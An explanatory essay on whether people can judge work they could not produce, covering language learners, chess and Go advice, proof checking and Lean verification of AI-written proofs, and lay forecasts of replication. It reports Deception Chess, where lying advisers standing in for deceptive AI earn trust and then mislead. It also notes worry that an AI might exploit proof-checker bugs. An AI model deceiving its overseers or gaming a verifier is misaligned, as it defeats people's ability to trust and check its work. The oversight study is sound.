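People can nevertheless be much better at correcting sentences than at speaking without errors. In 1975, Stephen Krashen and his co-author Pon described a Chinese-speaking woman who had learned English as an adult and graduated from an American college with top grades. She made simple mistakes in casual conversation, such as leaving the -s off "she goes". When the researchers showed her these mistakes afterwards, she could correct nearly all of them and usually explain the rule. However, she was only one learner, and an unusually able one. She also knew that each sentence contained a mistake, so she did not have to tell incorrect sentences from correct ones.

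Time accounts for much of the difference. In a 2005 study, Rod Ellis asked learners of English to judge sentences both within a few seconds and with no time limit, and they did much better without the limit. Learners who did well on the timed judgements also tended to do well on speaking tasks, such as retelling a story, while those who did well on untimed judgements of ungrammatical sentences tended to be better at explaining rules. When learners have to answer quickly, they seem to use much the same knowledge that they use in speech. With more time, they can also check a sentence against rules they have studied.

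When learners judge sentences at leisure but speak rapidly, time pressure may account for part of the gap between their judging and their producing. Krashen and Pon's learner wrote nearly correct English, so most of her apparent gap disappeared when she could produce at her own pace. A fairer test would compare the errors that learners catch in other people's essays with those they leave in their own after careful revision. It would also have to count the times they mark correct language as wrong.

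It also matters whether the judge sees one version or two. A learner who reads "it depends of the weather" on its own has to notice that something is wrong, and may need to recall "depends on" to be sure. If she sees it next to "it depends on the weather", she only has to recognise which is right. In this respect, judging a single piece is more like a recall test, while choosing between two is more like a multiple-choice test, except that both options may be wrong.

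## Can a weaker chess or Go player tell which move is better?

Chess and Go have two advantages over language tests for comparing judging with producing. Ratings show how well each person plays, and computer programs called engines can say how good almost any move is. Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results against other rated players. The system predicts a player's average score against an opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

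expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

A player should score about 64% against someone rated 100 points lower, and about 91% against someone rated 400 points lower.

According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, engines overtook people in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Before then, researchers had to ask a strong player how good a move was, and the answers could be poor. In 1988, Calderwood, Klein and Crandall compared the moves of three masters with those of three much weaker club players. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (2026) reports that a chess expert's ratings of the moves did not distinguish the two groups in slow games, although the masters should have beaten the club players almost every time.

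Engines are a much better standard, but they rate a move by what follows if both sides play extremely well. A weak player may do better with a simpler move if the best one leads to complications she can't handle.

Finding a good move, evaluating a position (saying who is ahead and by how much) and choosing between two suggested moves are different tasks, but in chess they are closely connected. A typical position has only 30 or 40 legal moves, so anyone who could always tell the better of two moves could, with enough time, compare them all and play perfectly. A novelist can't work this way, because there is no short list of possible novels. A chess player can still be better at judging moves than at finding them, either because she doesn't think of the best move during a game or because someone shows her what follows from it. A beginner who would never find a queen sacrifice may see the point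 once a friend plays out the checkmate, though she also has to check that the opponent had no better replies.

### Evaluating a position

In 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published the first major study of how chess players choose moves. He asked players to think aloud, and found that grandmasters considered about as many moves as candidate masters, strong players a few levels below them. *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity* notes that the grandmasters still found better moves, and did so faster. De Groot also reported that a world champion understood some positions better after five seconds than a candidate master did after 15 minutes. He tested very few players, but later studies also found that stronger players evaluate positions better.

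In 1979, Dennis Holding gave chess players three minutes to evaluate each position, and the stronger players were more accurate. All the players were below expert level, which starts at a rating of about 2,000.

Holding and Reynolds (1982) tested whether this advantage comes from recognising familiar positions. They briefly showed players random arrangements of pieces, which were unfamiliar to everyone. Stronger players remembered these no better than weaker ones, but they were better at searching for the best move. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, object that a memory test on the position shown misses most of what a player recognises. Players also recognise familiar patterns in the positions they imagine while looking ahead, and these patterns suggest further moves. On either view, a player has to judge many imagined positions to produce one move, so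 we should expect strong players to be good judges too.

In *Intuition in chess* (2023), Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues measured how closely playing strength and the ability to judge positions are related among very strong players. Their 63 participants ranged from candidate masters to world-class grandmasters, and eight had ratings above 2,700. Each player saw 56 positions from professional games for five seconds each, and judged them on a seven-step scale from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. The researchers measured how many steps each judgment was from the evaluation of the chess engine Fritz 12.

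Candidate masters were off by 1.58 steps on average, masters by 1.52, international players by 1.39 and world-class players by 1.17. Elo ratings explained 44% of the variance in players' average errors (a correlation of 0.66). The relationship is strong partly because the ratings covered a wide range.

The errors were surprisingly large. The positions were spread evenly over the seven steps, so someone who called every position equal would have been off by 1.71 steps on average. After a five-second look, candidate masters did only slightly better. On the line that Chassy and colleagues fitted to their data, a player rated about 1,990 would do no better than someone who always answered "equal", although that rating is just outside the range they tested.

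The world-class group's ratings averaged 585 points above the candidate masters', enough to score about 97% against them, yet the world-class group's errors were only about a quarter smaller. One explanation is that a player makes dozens of decisions in a game, so a small advantage in judging each position can add up to a very large one in results. Players also have more than five seconds per move in most games, and the strongest may gain more from the extra time to calculate.

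### Choosing among one's own ideas

Other studies ask players to list several moves and then pick one, which separates thinking of a move from judging it. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (Medvegy et al., 2022) gave 34 players four positions. The players had 15 seconds to write down a move, 45 more seconds to list other moves worth considering, and four more minutes to make a final choice. Two grandmasters, helped by an engine, scored the moves from 1 to 5.

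The researchers were testing a rule called "take the first", under which experts think of their best option first and should usually choose it. The results largely fitted the rule. Players often kept their first move, and the moves they listed later tended to be worse. Extra time helped players just below master level but not masters.

*Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with 92 weaker players. This time the first move was not clearly better than the later ones. The players listed 2.2 moves on average and kept the first in 37% of cases. Raab and colleagues take this as a sign that the players relied on the rule, but a random pick from such a short list would keep the first move about as often.

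A player whose first idea is no better than her third has more to gain from comparing them, if she can tell which is best. Moxley and colleagues found in 2012 that, in complex positions, both weaker and stronger players tended to improve on their first idea when they had five minutes to think. The players may have improved by calculating further rather than by recognising the better of two moves. These studies also don't cover good moves that never occurred to the player, which are often what an adviser offers.

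### Advice from a stronger player

In the summer of 2023, Elias Bouacida, Renaud Foucart and Maya Jalloul tested how tournament players in Lebanon use advice. The 102 players evaluated 20 positions, judging whether White or Black had the advantage and whether it was small or large. After each set of ten, they saw an adviser's answers to the same positions and had four minutes to change their own. They knew the researchers would pick one of their answers at random and pay $10 if it was correct.

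One adviser was an International Master with a rating of 2,335, higher than any of the players', who answered 75% of the positions correctly. The other was an unrated recreational player who answered only 15% correctly, less than the 25% expected from guessing. Some players knew which adviser had given the answers, while the rest knew only that the two were equally likely.

Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, split the players into a lower-rated and a higher-rated half. Most of the lower half had no rating at all. Both groups improved by 9.6 percentage points on the positions for which they later received the strong adviser's answers. Both could have improved much more, as the table shows. Its last row estimates how players would have done if they had always recognised the correct answer when either they or the adviser had given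 it. That estimate comes from an earlier version of the paper, *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* (2024).

| Share of correct answers | Lower-rated half | Higher-rated half |
|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 32.9% | 41.2% |
| After the strong adviser's answers | 42.5% | 50.8% |
| If they had always copied the strong adviser | 75% | 75% |
| If they had always picked the correct answer of the two | about 81% | about 84% |

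In the lower-rated half, always choosing the better of the two answers would have gained about 48 points, five times as much as the players gained. Much of this shortfall arose because players were reluctant to trust the adviser, not because they couldn't compare answers. When lower-rated players knew that the strong adviser disagreed with them, they still kept their own answer 47% of the time, and higher-rated players kept theirs 53% of the time. Both groups could have done better without any skill at judging positions, simply by believing the adviser's rating.

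The players may also have been better judges than they appear from their low scores before advice. Someone who always knew which side was ahead, but could only guess by how much, would get half the answers right. If the players were guessing the size of the advantage in this way, the lower-rated half picked the right side about 66% of the time and the higher-rated half about 82%. Knowing who would be ahead after each of two moves is often enough to choose between them.

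The players who did not know which adviser they had are a better test of judging, because they had only the answers to judge by. Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that these players could tell good advice from bad. When they disagreed with the adviser, higher-rated players kept their own answer 80% of the time and lower-rated players 64%. An adviser chosen at random from the two would be right 45% of the time, so both groups would have done better on average by always copying the advice.

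Players could have judged the adviser by how often it agreed with them. Before seeing any advice, the higher-rated players had given the same answer as the strong adviser on 42% of positions and the same as the weak one on 27%. For the lower-rated players, the figures were 34% and 28%. Over ten positions, a higher-rated player who relied only on this clue could identify the adviser correctly about 70% of the time. A lower-rated player could do so about 58% of the time, not much better than chance. Dunning's graders, who marked other people's answers against their own, had the same problem.

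Players in the experiment were slightly more likely to change an answer the further it was from the correct one. This could happen even if they had no ability to recognise good advice, because the strong adviser disagreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones, and players hardly ever changed an answer when the adviser agreed with it.

Advisers usually explain their answers, but the players in this experiment saw only a list of answers, with no reasons and no moves to show how the advantage would grow. They had an average of 24 seconds for each position.

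### Advisers who may be lying

In October 2023, a LessWrong user called Zane posted a question about lying to chess players to study AI alignment. The aim was to find out whether people could safely use advice from AI systems that know more than they do and might be deceiving them. In the games that followed, known as Deception Chess, a weaker player with three stronger advisers faced a computer opponent. Two of the advisers secretly wanted the player to lose, and the player did not know which one was honest.

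The player won the first game, but he was not far below his advisers in strength, and he never worked out which of them to trust. At the end, he thought it 70% likely that one of the liars was the honest adviser. The liars had recommended mostly good moves in the first half of the game to gain his trust, and one of them talked him out of a mistake that the honest adviser had suggested.

In the second game, the player was new to chess and had trouble with the notation for moves. The honest adviser insisted that capturing a rook would be a terrible blunder, but one of the liars recommended it. The player was running short of time and took the rook. He lost his queen on the next move and later the game. He had identified one liar but hadn't realised there were two.

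Zane organised only these two games, and one win in two is compatible with a true winning rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. He ran no comparison games in which the same players had no advisers or only honest ones, so nobody knows whether the advice helped the first player or hurt the second. The games are more useful as illustrations of what can go wrong. A liar may give good advice until it matters, so a player can't judge an adviser by the early moves. A warning also helps little if the player has no time to check it.

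Asking players to choose a single move would be a quicker and more informative test. Richard Willis's *AI debate* (2023) came closer to this by challenging readers with a written debate between two imaginary AIs about a chess position. With enough positions and players, researchers could measure how often people pick the better move with and without the arguments, and how the results change with rating. They could also vary the difference between the two moves, from a lost queen to a fraction of a pawn. A beginner may choose well when one move loses a queen but do no better than chance when the difference is a fraction of a pawn.

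### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Professionals generally avoided such moves because they gave the opponent solid territory along the side in exchange for less certain influence in the centre.

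Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, found the move very strange, and his co-commentator, Chris Garlock, thought it was a mistake. Lee spent more than ten minutes on his reply. Fan Hui, a weaker professional who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo, was also surprised at first but soon came to admire the move and called it beautiful. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would have played it at about one in ten thousand.

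Move 37 became famous as a brilliant idea that experts had failed to recognise. AlphaGo won the game, but this is weak evidence that the move was brilliant, because AlphaGo won the match 4–1 and might have won this second game with an ordinary move. The professionals' first reactions show that even people near the top of a field can struggle to judge a move that breaks its usual rules. Fan Hui's change of mind suggests that some of them could recognise move 37's merits after studying it, although knowing how strong AlphaGo was may have made him look harder for reasons to admire the move.

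In the fourth game, Lee played a surprising move of his own, move 78, and AlphaGo misjudged the position. According to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, the program made a mistake on its next move, but its evaluation didn't reflect this until around move 87. Lee won, and professionals praised move 78 as brilliant, although later analysis suggested that a correct reply would have defeated it.

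Once strong engines became widely available, professionals could check such moves for themselves. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used an engine to grade more than 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo. Players also tried new moves more often, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves.

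Professionals evidently learned something from programs much stronger than themselves, but the data do not show how much of what they learned was better judgement. Players can memorise an engine's favourite openings without understanding them, and Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that professionals improved most in the early part of the game, where memorised moves are most useful. However, players who study with an engine can also try out their own replies and see why they fail, which was not possible from a single look at move 37.

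Engines can misjudge positions that a much weaker player understands. In 2023, the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program by slowly surrounding one of its large groups of stones while drawing its moves to other parts of the board. A different program had found this weakness, and Pelrine learned to exploit it without computer help during play. The engine did not detect the danger even when the group was almost surrounded, though Pelrine said a human would easily have seen it.

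## Can students and mathematicians tell a valid proof from an invalid one?

Unlike a bad chess move, which usually hurts the player before the game ends, a bad proof can go unnoticed for years because its conclusion may be true anyway. Until recently, the only way to check whether a proof was valid was to read it carefully. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, call this kind of reading validation. The reader checks that each step follows from what came before, supplies any reasons the writer left out, and makes sure that the argument proves the theorem in question and not a different one.

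All this can take much longer than reading the words. Selden and Selden still think that writing a proof demands more than checking one in one respect, because more ideas have to occur to the writer, and at the right time. Ryle thought much the same about performing in general.

### Four attempts at one theorem

The theorem in Selden and Selden's study was that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is also a multiple of 3, where n is any positive whole number. In a take-home test, one student tried to prove it roughly like this:

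1. Suppose n² is a multiple of 3, so n² = 3x for some whole number x.
2. Then n × n = 3x.
3. Therefore n is a multiple of 3.

The first two lines are fine, but the third does not follow from them. If we replace 3 with 4, the same reasoning would show that n is a multiple of 4 whenever n² is, which is false, since 2² is a multiple of 4 and 2 is not. A proof has to use some fact about 3 that isn't true of 4, and this student gives none.

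Another student did find a valid proof that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too. Any number that is not a multiple of 3 has the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2. The squares of these are 3(3k² + 2k) + 1 and 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1, and neither is a multiple of 3. The same argument fails for 4, as it should, because the square of 4k + 2 is a multiple of 4 although 4k + 2 is not.

A third student assumed that n² is a multiple of 3 and immediately wrote n = 3m, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove. Apart from a slip at the end, the rest of the argument shows the converse of the theorem, that n² is a multiple of 3 if n is. Someone who checks only the algebra will find little wrong. The fourth attempt was a muddle of errors, some of which did not affect the argument.

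In Selden and Selden's study, eight undergraduates, about a month into a course on writing proofs, judged these four arguments. On first reading, 15 of their 32 judgments were right (46%), which Selden and Selden describe as no better than chance. That is a little harsh, because the students said they were unsure in nine of the other cases. When they gave a definite answer, they were right in 15 of 23 cases, and none rejected the valid proof.

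By the end of the hour, 26 of the 32 verdicts were right (81%). Rejecting every argument would have scored 75%, but all eight students accepted the valid proof, and they rejected the flawed arguments 18 times out of 24. The interviewer, who taught the course, never told them which arguments were valid but may have helped them by asking questions that drew their attention to the weak points. But one student who had accepted the converse argument changed her mind after half a minute of silent thought, and nothing the interviewer had said seems to explain why.

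The students mostly looked for mistakes within a line, such as one letter standing for two different numbers, and seldom asked whether the argument as a whole proved the theorem. They also relied on whether they felt they understood the argument. The one student who still accepted the converse argument at the end wrote that it was the easiest of the four to understand.

Students had similar trouble with more advanced material. *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (Weber, 2008) describes a 2005 experiment in which Weber and Lara Alcock showed 13 students a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Only six students rejected it.

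### How mathematicians read a proof

*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) compared 18 first-year students with 12 research mathematicians at the same British university. Everyone judged the same four arguments and two more, while cameras hidden in the screen recorded their eye movements.

| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
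|---|---|---|
| Muddle of errors | 0 | 9 |
| Valid proof | 7 | 11 |
| Missing reason | 5 | 4 |
| Converse | 0 | 11 |
| Integral of 1/x | 6 | 11 |
| Infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1 | 0 | 8 |

The last argument in the table has a true conclusion but depends on a false claim, that any number leaving a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. All 12 mathematicians rejected this argument and the other two with clear mistakes. The students could hardly tell these three arguments from the valid proof, rejecting the three arguments 48% of the time and the proof 39% of the time.

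The argument with the missing reason is the only one that a larger share of the mathematicians than of the students accepted. A likely explanation is that mathematicians know that a prime number which divides a product must divide one of the factors. Since 3 is prime, this fact justifies the last line, and experts may find it too familiar to need stating. A student who doesn't know it sees only a gap. Knowing more can therefore make a reader more forgiving, which is a disadvantage when judging whether the writer knew the reason.

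The students and mathematicians did not differ significantly in how long they took. Both groups spent about six minutes in total looking at formulae. This was 55% of the students' time but 45% of the mathematicians', because the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which contain most of the logic. The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines.

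Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reason that connects one line to the next. In the argument about primes, they identified six steps between lines that needed a reason and two that didn't. The mathematicians looked back and forth across the steps that needed a reason 14.9 more times than across the others, compared with 5.0 more times for the students. The mathematicians' larger difference may come partly from rereading more, since there were three times as many steps that needed a reason. Eye movements also can't show whether a reader found the missing reason.

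People don't always read proofs the way they say they do. Several mathematicians told Weber that they first skim a proof to get the overall idea and then go back for the details. But in Inglis and Alcock's eye-tracking study, half the reading time had passed, on average, before a mathematician first looked at the last line. One said afterwards that she usually skims first, but her eye movements showed no initial skim. Similarly, several of Selden and Selden's students said they would try a proof out on an example, but few did.

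### Where mathematicians disagree

Five of the 12 mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's study rejected the valid proof about multiples of 3, even though mathematicians often say they hardly ever disagree about whether a proof is valid. Weber had already given the same four arguments to eight mathematicians, who were unanimous about only two of them. At most two dissented on each of the others.

Some of these disagreements are about presentation. One mathematician rejected the valid proof because it had most of the ingredients but in the wrong order and without explanation. He knew that a student had written it, which can affect the verdict. In the interviews for *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether they thought a colleague or a student had written them. A student may skip a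 step because she can't fill it in, whereas a colleague presumably can.

The disagreement over the integral of 1/x was more mathematical. The argument takes the usual formula for integrating a power of x, which fails when the power is −1, and lets the power approach −1. This gives the correct answer, the natural logarithm, but it assumes without justification that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit. One mathematician also complained that she couldn't tell which definitions of the logarithm and the exponential function the argument used. Six of the 12 mathematicians still accepted it.

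*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a single argument from undergraduate calculus, and again found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept the argument than pure mathematicians, which suggests that the disagreement was partly about how much a proof has to spell out. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it, perhaps because they had found a particular fault, while the others had only failed to find one.

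In *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) had 94 mathematicians judge five arguments and found strong agreement about the ones that used standard methods. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and one that relied on a computer, and they knew that colleagues might see these differently. Together, the studies suggest that mathematicians agree very well about definite errors, less well about how much a writer may leave out, and least about unusual kinds of argument.

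Mathematicians can also disagree about how good a valid proof is, although how they are asked seems to matter. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked mathematicians to assess one proof's beauty, intricacy, precision and usefulness, and found widespread disagreement about all four. In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues instead used comparative judgement on several proofs of the same proposition, and 38 mathematicians agreed very closely about which ones explained it best.

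### Does proving help with checking?

Mathematicians are better than students at writing proofs and much better at catching errors in them, but they have also read far more proofs. As with Hume's critics, it is therefore hard to say whether practice at writing or at reading helps them catch errors.

In Selden and Selden's interviews, the students tried to prove the theorem before they saw the four arguments. Only two succeeded, and they were the only two who recognised that one of the arguments proved the converse. If two of the eight had recognised this at random, the chance that they would be the two who proved the theorem would have been 1 in 28. This is only weak evidence that proving helps with checking, because there were so few students and the researchers noticed the pattern afterwards. Seven of the eight eventually rejected that argument, so most of them did so without recognising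 that it proved the converse.

Having worked on a problem can also mislead a judge. One of the two successful students had mistakenly proved the converse before finding her proof. When she read the muddled argument, she wrongly concluded that it made the same mistake.

Practice in checking proofs might also help students write them, since writing a proof involves checking it. Selden and Selden recommend that students practise on other students' real attempts, because the faulty proofs in textbooks usually contain a single planted error. The students they interviewed got better at checking within an hour, which suggests that people can learn the skill fairly quickly, but the interviews did not test whether the students went on to write better proofs.

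### Checking a proof that nobody has read

Mathematicians don't always check every line of a published proof they read. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, found that they sometimes rely on other mathematicians having read it. With a proof assistant, they can rely on a computer program instead. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and the program checks every step against the basic rules of logic. It would not accept the three-line argument about multiples of 3 until someone justified the last line, for example with the theorem about primes and products.

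Writing proofs in this form used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). AI systems can now do much of this work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had generated a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is written for Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Lean's library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite.

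On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from what mathematicians expect. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release contained only a four-page note and the Lean code, with no paper. The code ran to 17 million lines, which would take about 590 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day.

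The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had run the code through Lean without errors. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This check matters because Lean lets users add their own axioms, and anyone who added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could prove it in one line.

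All of this depends on the checker being sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid proof. Lean checks every proof with a small core program called the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that in 2026 AI models helped people find several bugs in the kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had never seen one do so unless somebody asked it to.

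The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different people. Like averaging several markers' scores, this fails if they all make the same mistake. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities also used two checkers, including Breitner's, that come with formal soundness proofs based on set theory. The communities ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere.

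Few, if any, of the people who ran these checks could have found the proof themselves. With a proof assistant, people can therefore judge whether a proof is valid even when it is far beyond what they could produce. They still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means, which no checker can do for them.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of how easy it is to misstate a theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a version that covers all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone defined "prime" so that no number qualified, every claim about all primes would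 be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because Mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts had carefully checked. Volunteers put this statement in a separate file and used two programs to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that. Readers of other AI-written mathematics need to be more careful. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. For about 38 of 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never said that the code did so, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it. Three of the papers without code were retracted because of a sign error.

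Some statements are themselves too long to check at a glance. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib to state. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions written by AI. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification, and the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

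## Can lay people tell which scientific findings will hold up?

No program can verify a psychology finding the way a proof assistant verifies a proof, but researchers can repeat the study with new data, which they call replication. Unlike judgments of essays or paintings, judgments of research can therefore be checked against a result that comes after they are made and doesn't depend on what experts think of the work.

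Researchers usually count a replication as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, attempted to replicate 164 papers, and 49% succeeded by this standard. Under 12 other definitions of success, the share ranged from 29% to 75%. A replication can also miss a real effect by chance, or differ from the original study in a way that affects the result. For example, someone repeating a 2009 study that asked Americans about President Obama has to decide whether to ask about Obama again or about the current president. Even a perfect judge of which effects are real would therefore mispredict some replication results.

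### Judging from a short description

Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a PhD in psychology to predict whether 27 prominent findings would replicate. Just over half were first-year students at the University of Amsterdam, and most of the others were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. One group of 123 read only a short, plain description of each study, and 59% of their predictions were right.

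The other 110 people also learned how strong the original evidence was, and they were right 67% of the time. They saw a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if the effect exists than if it doesn't, and an explanation in words, such as "moderate evidence" for a Bayes factor of 4.6. Since 14 of the 27 findings had replicated, anyone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 52%. The people who saw only a description scored seven percentage points higher than that.

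The lay people could judge whether a finding sounded plausible, but they could not check the study itself, because the descriptions left out nearly everything they would have needed. The British Psychological Society gives the example of a study in which looking at Rodin's statue *The Thinker* supposedly made people less religious. The finding failed to replicate, and the study's lead author later called it "outright silly".

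Plausibility is a sensible guide to whether a finding will hold up. Suppose that studies detect a real effect 80% of the time and report an effect 5% of the time when none exists. If half of the hypotheses that researchers test are true, 94% of the positive results will be real. If only one in twenty is true, 46% will be real, although the evidence in each paper looks just as good. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*, Hoogeveen and her co-authors concluded that the preference for newsworthy results in science is a problem, because the counterintuitive ones replicate least often.

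However, someone who relies on plausibility is judging the claim, not the study. She will pass a careless study of something everybody already believes and mark down a careful study that finds something strange. Zimmer (2026) recounts in the New York Times that the geochemist Clair Patterson startled other scientists in 1953 by dating the Earth to 4.5 billion years, 1.2 billion more than earlier estimates, and that his critics failed to prove him wrong. Lay people also have a lifetime's experience of how people behave but very little of how cells or mice do, so there is no good reason to expect the same 59% in biology.

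### What a crowd adds

A judge who is right 59% of the time is not much use alone, but a crowd of them could be. If 25 such judges vote and their errors are independent, the chance that at least 13 are right is

Σ (from k = 13 to 25) C(25, k) × 0.59^k × 0.41^(25−k) ≈ 0.82

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 25. With 123 judges, the majority would be right about 98% of the time, and a questionnaire could almost take the place of replication.

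Real judges' errors are not independent, because people tend to find the same things plausible. Suppose that 75 of 100 findings are true if they sound plausible and false if they don't, and each judge is right about these 70% of the time. The other 25 sound plausible but are false, or sound implausible but are true, and each judge is right about them only 26% of the time. Each judge still scores 59% overall. But a majority vote of 25 judges will now get nearly all of the first kind right and nearly all of the second kind wrong, for a total of about 74%. Adding more judges will not raise the total above 75%.

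Lay people can be poor judges of which findings will replicate. In *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022) gave Mechanical Turk workers the abstract and part of the methods from 89 psychology papers, in the original wording. About 50 people judged each study. Their average forecast put the chance of replication above 50% for all 89, but only 36 had replicated, so the crowd was right 40% of the time. Only 13% of the individual forecasts were below 50%. If these were spread evenly across studies that replicated and those that didn't, as the data suggest, a single worker was right about 43% of the time, slightly more often than the crowd, because averaging hid the few pessimistic forecasts.

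The crowd's ranking of the studies was also not significantly related to which ones replicated. The workers were not careless, since they answered correctly 92% of the time when asked how many participants a study had. They put more trust in papers they found easy to understand. When workers said an abstract was very clear, they gave the finding a 74% chance of replicating on average, and 32% of those findings replicated. When they said they had no idea what the abstract was about, they gave the finding a 61% chance on average, and 52% replicated.

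Wang and colleagues point out that Hoogeveen's participants read summaries written by experts, while their own read technical text that may have made the studies look more rigorous. The team had also removed the results, so participants couldn't see how strong the evidence was. And it was hard to predict which studies would replicate. Researchers who answered a survey on 40 findings from the same replication project got 58% right, but would have got 62% by predicting that every finding would fail to replicate.

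### Beginners against experienced assessors

In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci and colleagues (2025) compared how people with different amounts of research training judged the same claims. The claims came from 100 preprints (papers posted before peer review) from the first months of the pandemic. The 88 beginners were undergraduates at an American university. The 98 experienced assessors were mostly graduate students and early-career researchers, averaging eight publications each. The experienced group scored 11.9 out of 22 on a quiz about statistics and research practices, compared with 6.6 for the beginners.

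Participants first privately estimated how likely each claim was to replicate. They then saw the estimates and reasons of others in their group, discussed them, and revised their own estimates. Independent teams later ran 29 replications large enough to be informative, and 19 succeeded.

After discussion, the beginners classified 69% of the claims correctly and the experienced assessors 61%. This gap doesn't necessarily reflect badly on research training, because someone who answered "replicates" every time would have scored 66%, and the beginners were somewhat more optimistic, which helps when most claims replicate.

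On the study's other measure, the two groups scored almost the same, with 0.58 for the beginners and 0.57 for the experienced participants. This measure is 1 minus the distance between a person's estimate and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it didn't. It rewards extreme forecasts. Someone who was certain that every claim would replicate would have scored 0.66, higher than either group.

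The correlation between forecasts and outcomes is more informative, and it was weak, at 0.18 for the beginners and 0.25 for the experienced assessors. With only 29 claims, each figure is compatible with anything from no skill to a correlation of about 0.5. The experienced assessors agreed much more closely than the beginners did with a prediction market in which other researchers traded on the same 100 claims (0.68 against 0.35). They evidently shared the traders' ideas about what makes a study trustworthy, but they were not detectably more accurate than the beginners.

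Expertise in the subject might have helped more than general training. The claims ranged from humour in Italy during lockdown to the severity of COVID-19 in older Mexican adults, and hardly anyone is an expert on all of these topics. Groups of experienced assessors did better than groups of beginners on the 16 replications that collected new data (72% against 63%), but worse on the 13 that used existing data (54% against 69%). With so few claims, both differences could easily be due to chance.

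### Expert surveys and prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay one token if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the chance is 75% will buy at a price of 0.60 tokens, and her buying pushes the price up. The final price serves as the market's forecast. People who think they know more can stake more, whereas a survey average usually counts everyone equally.

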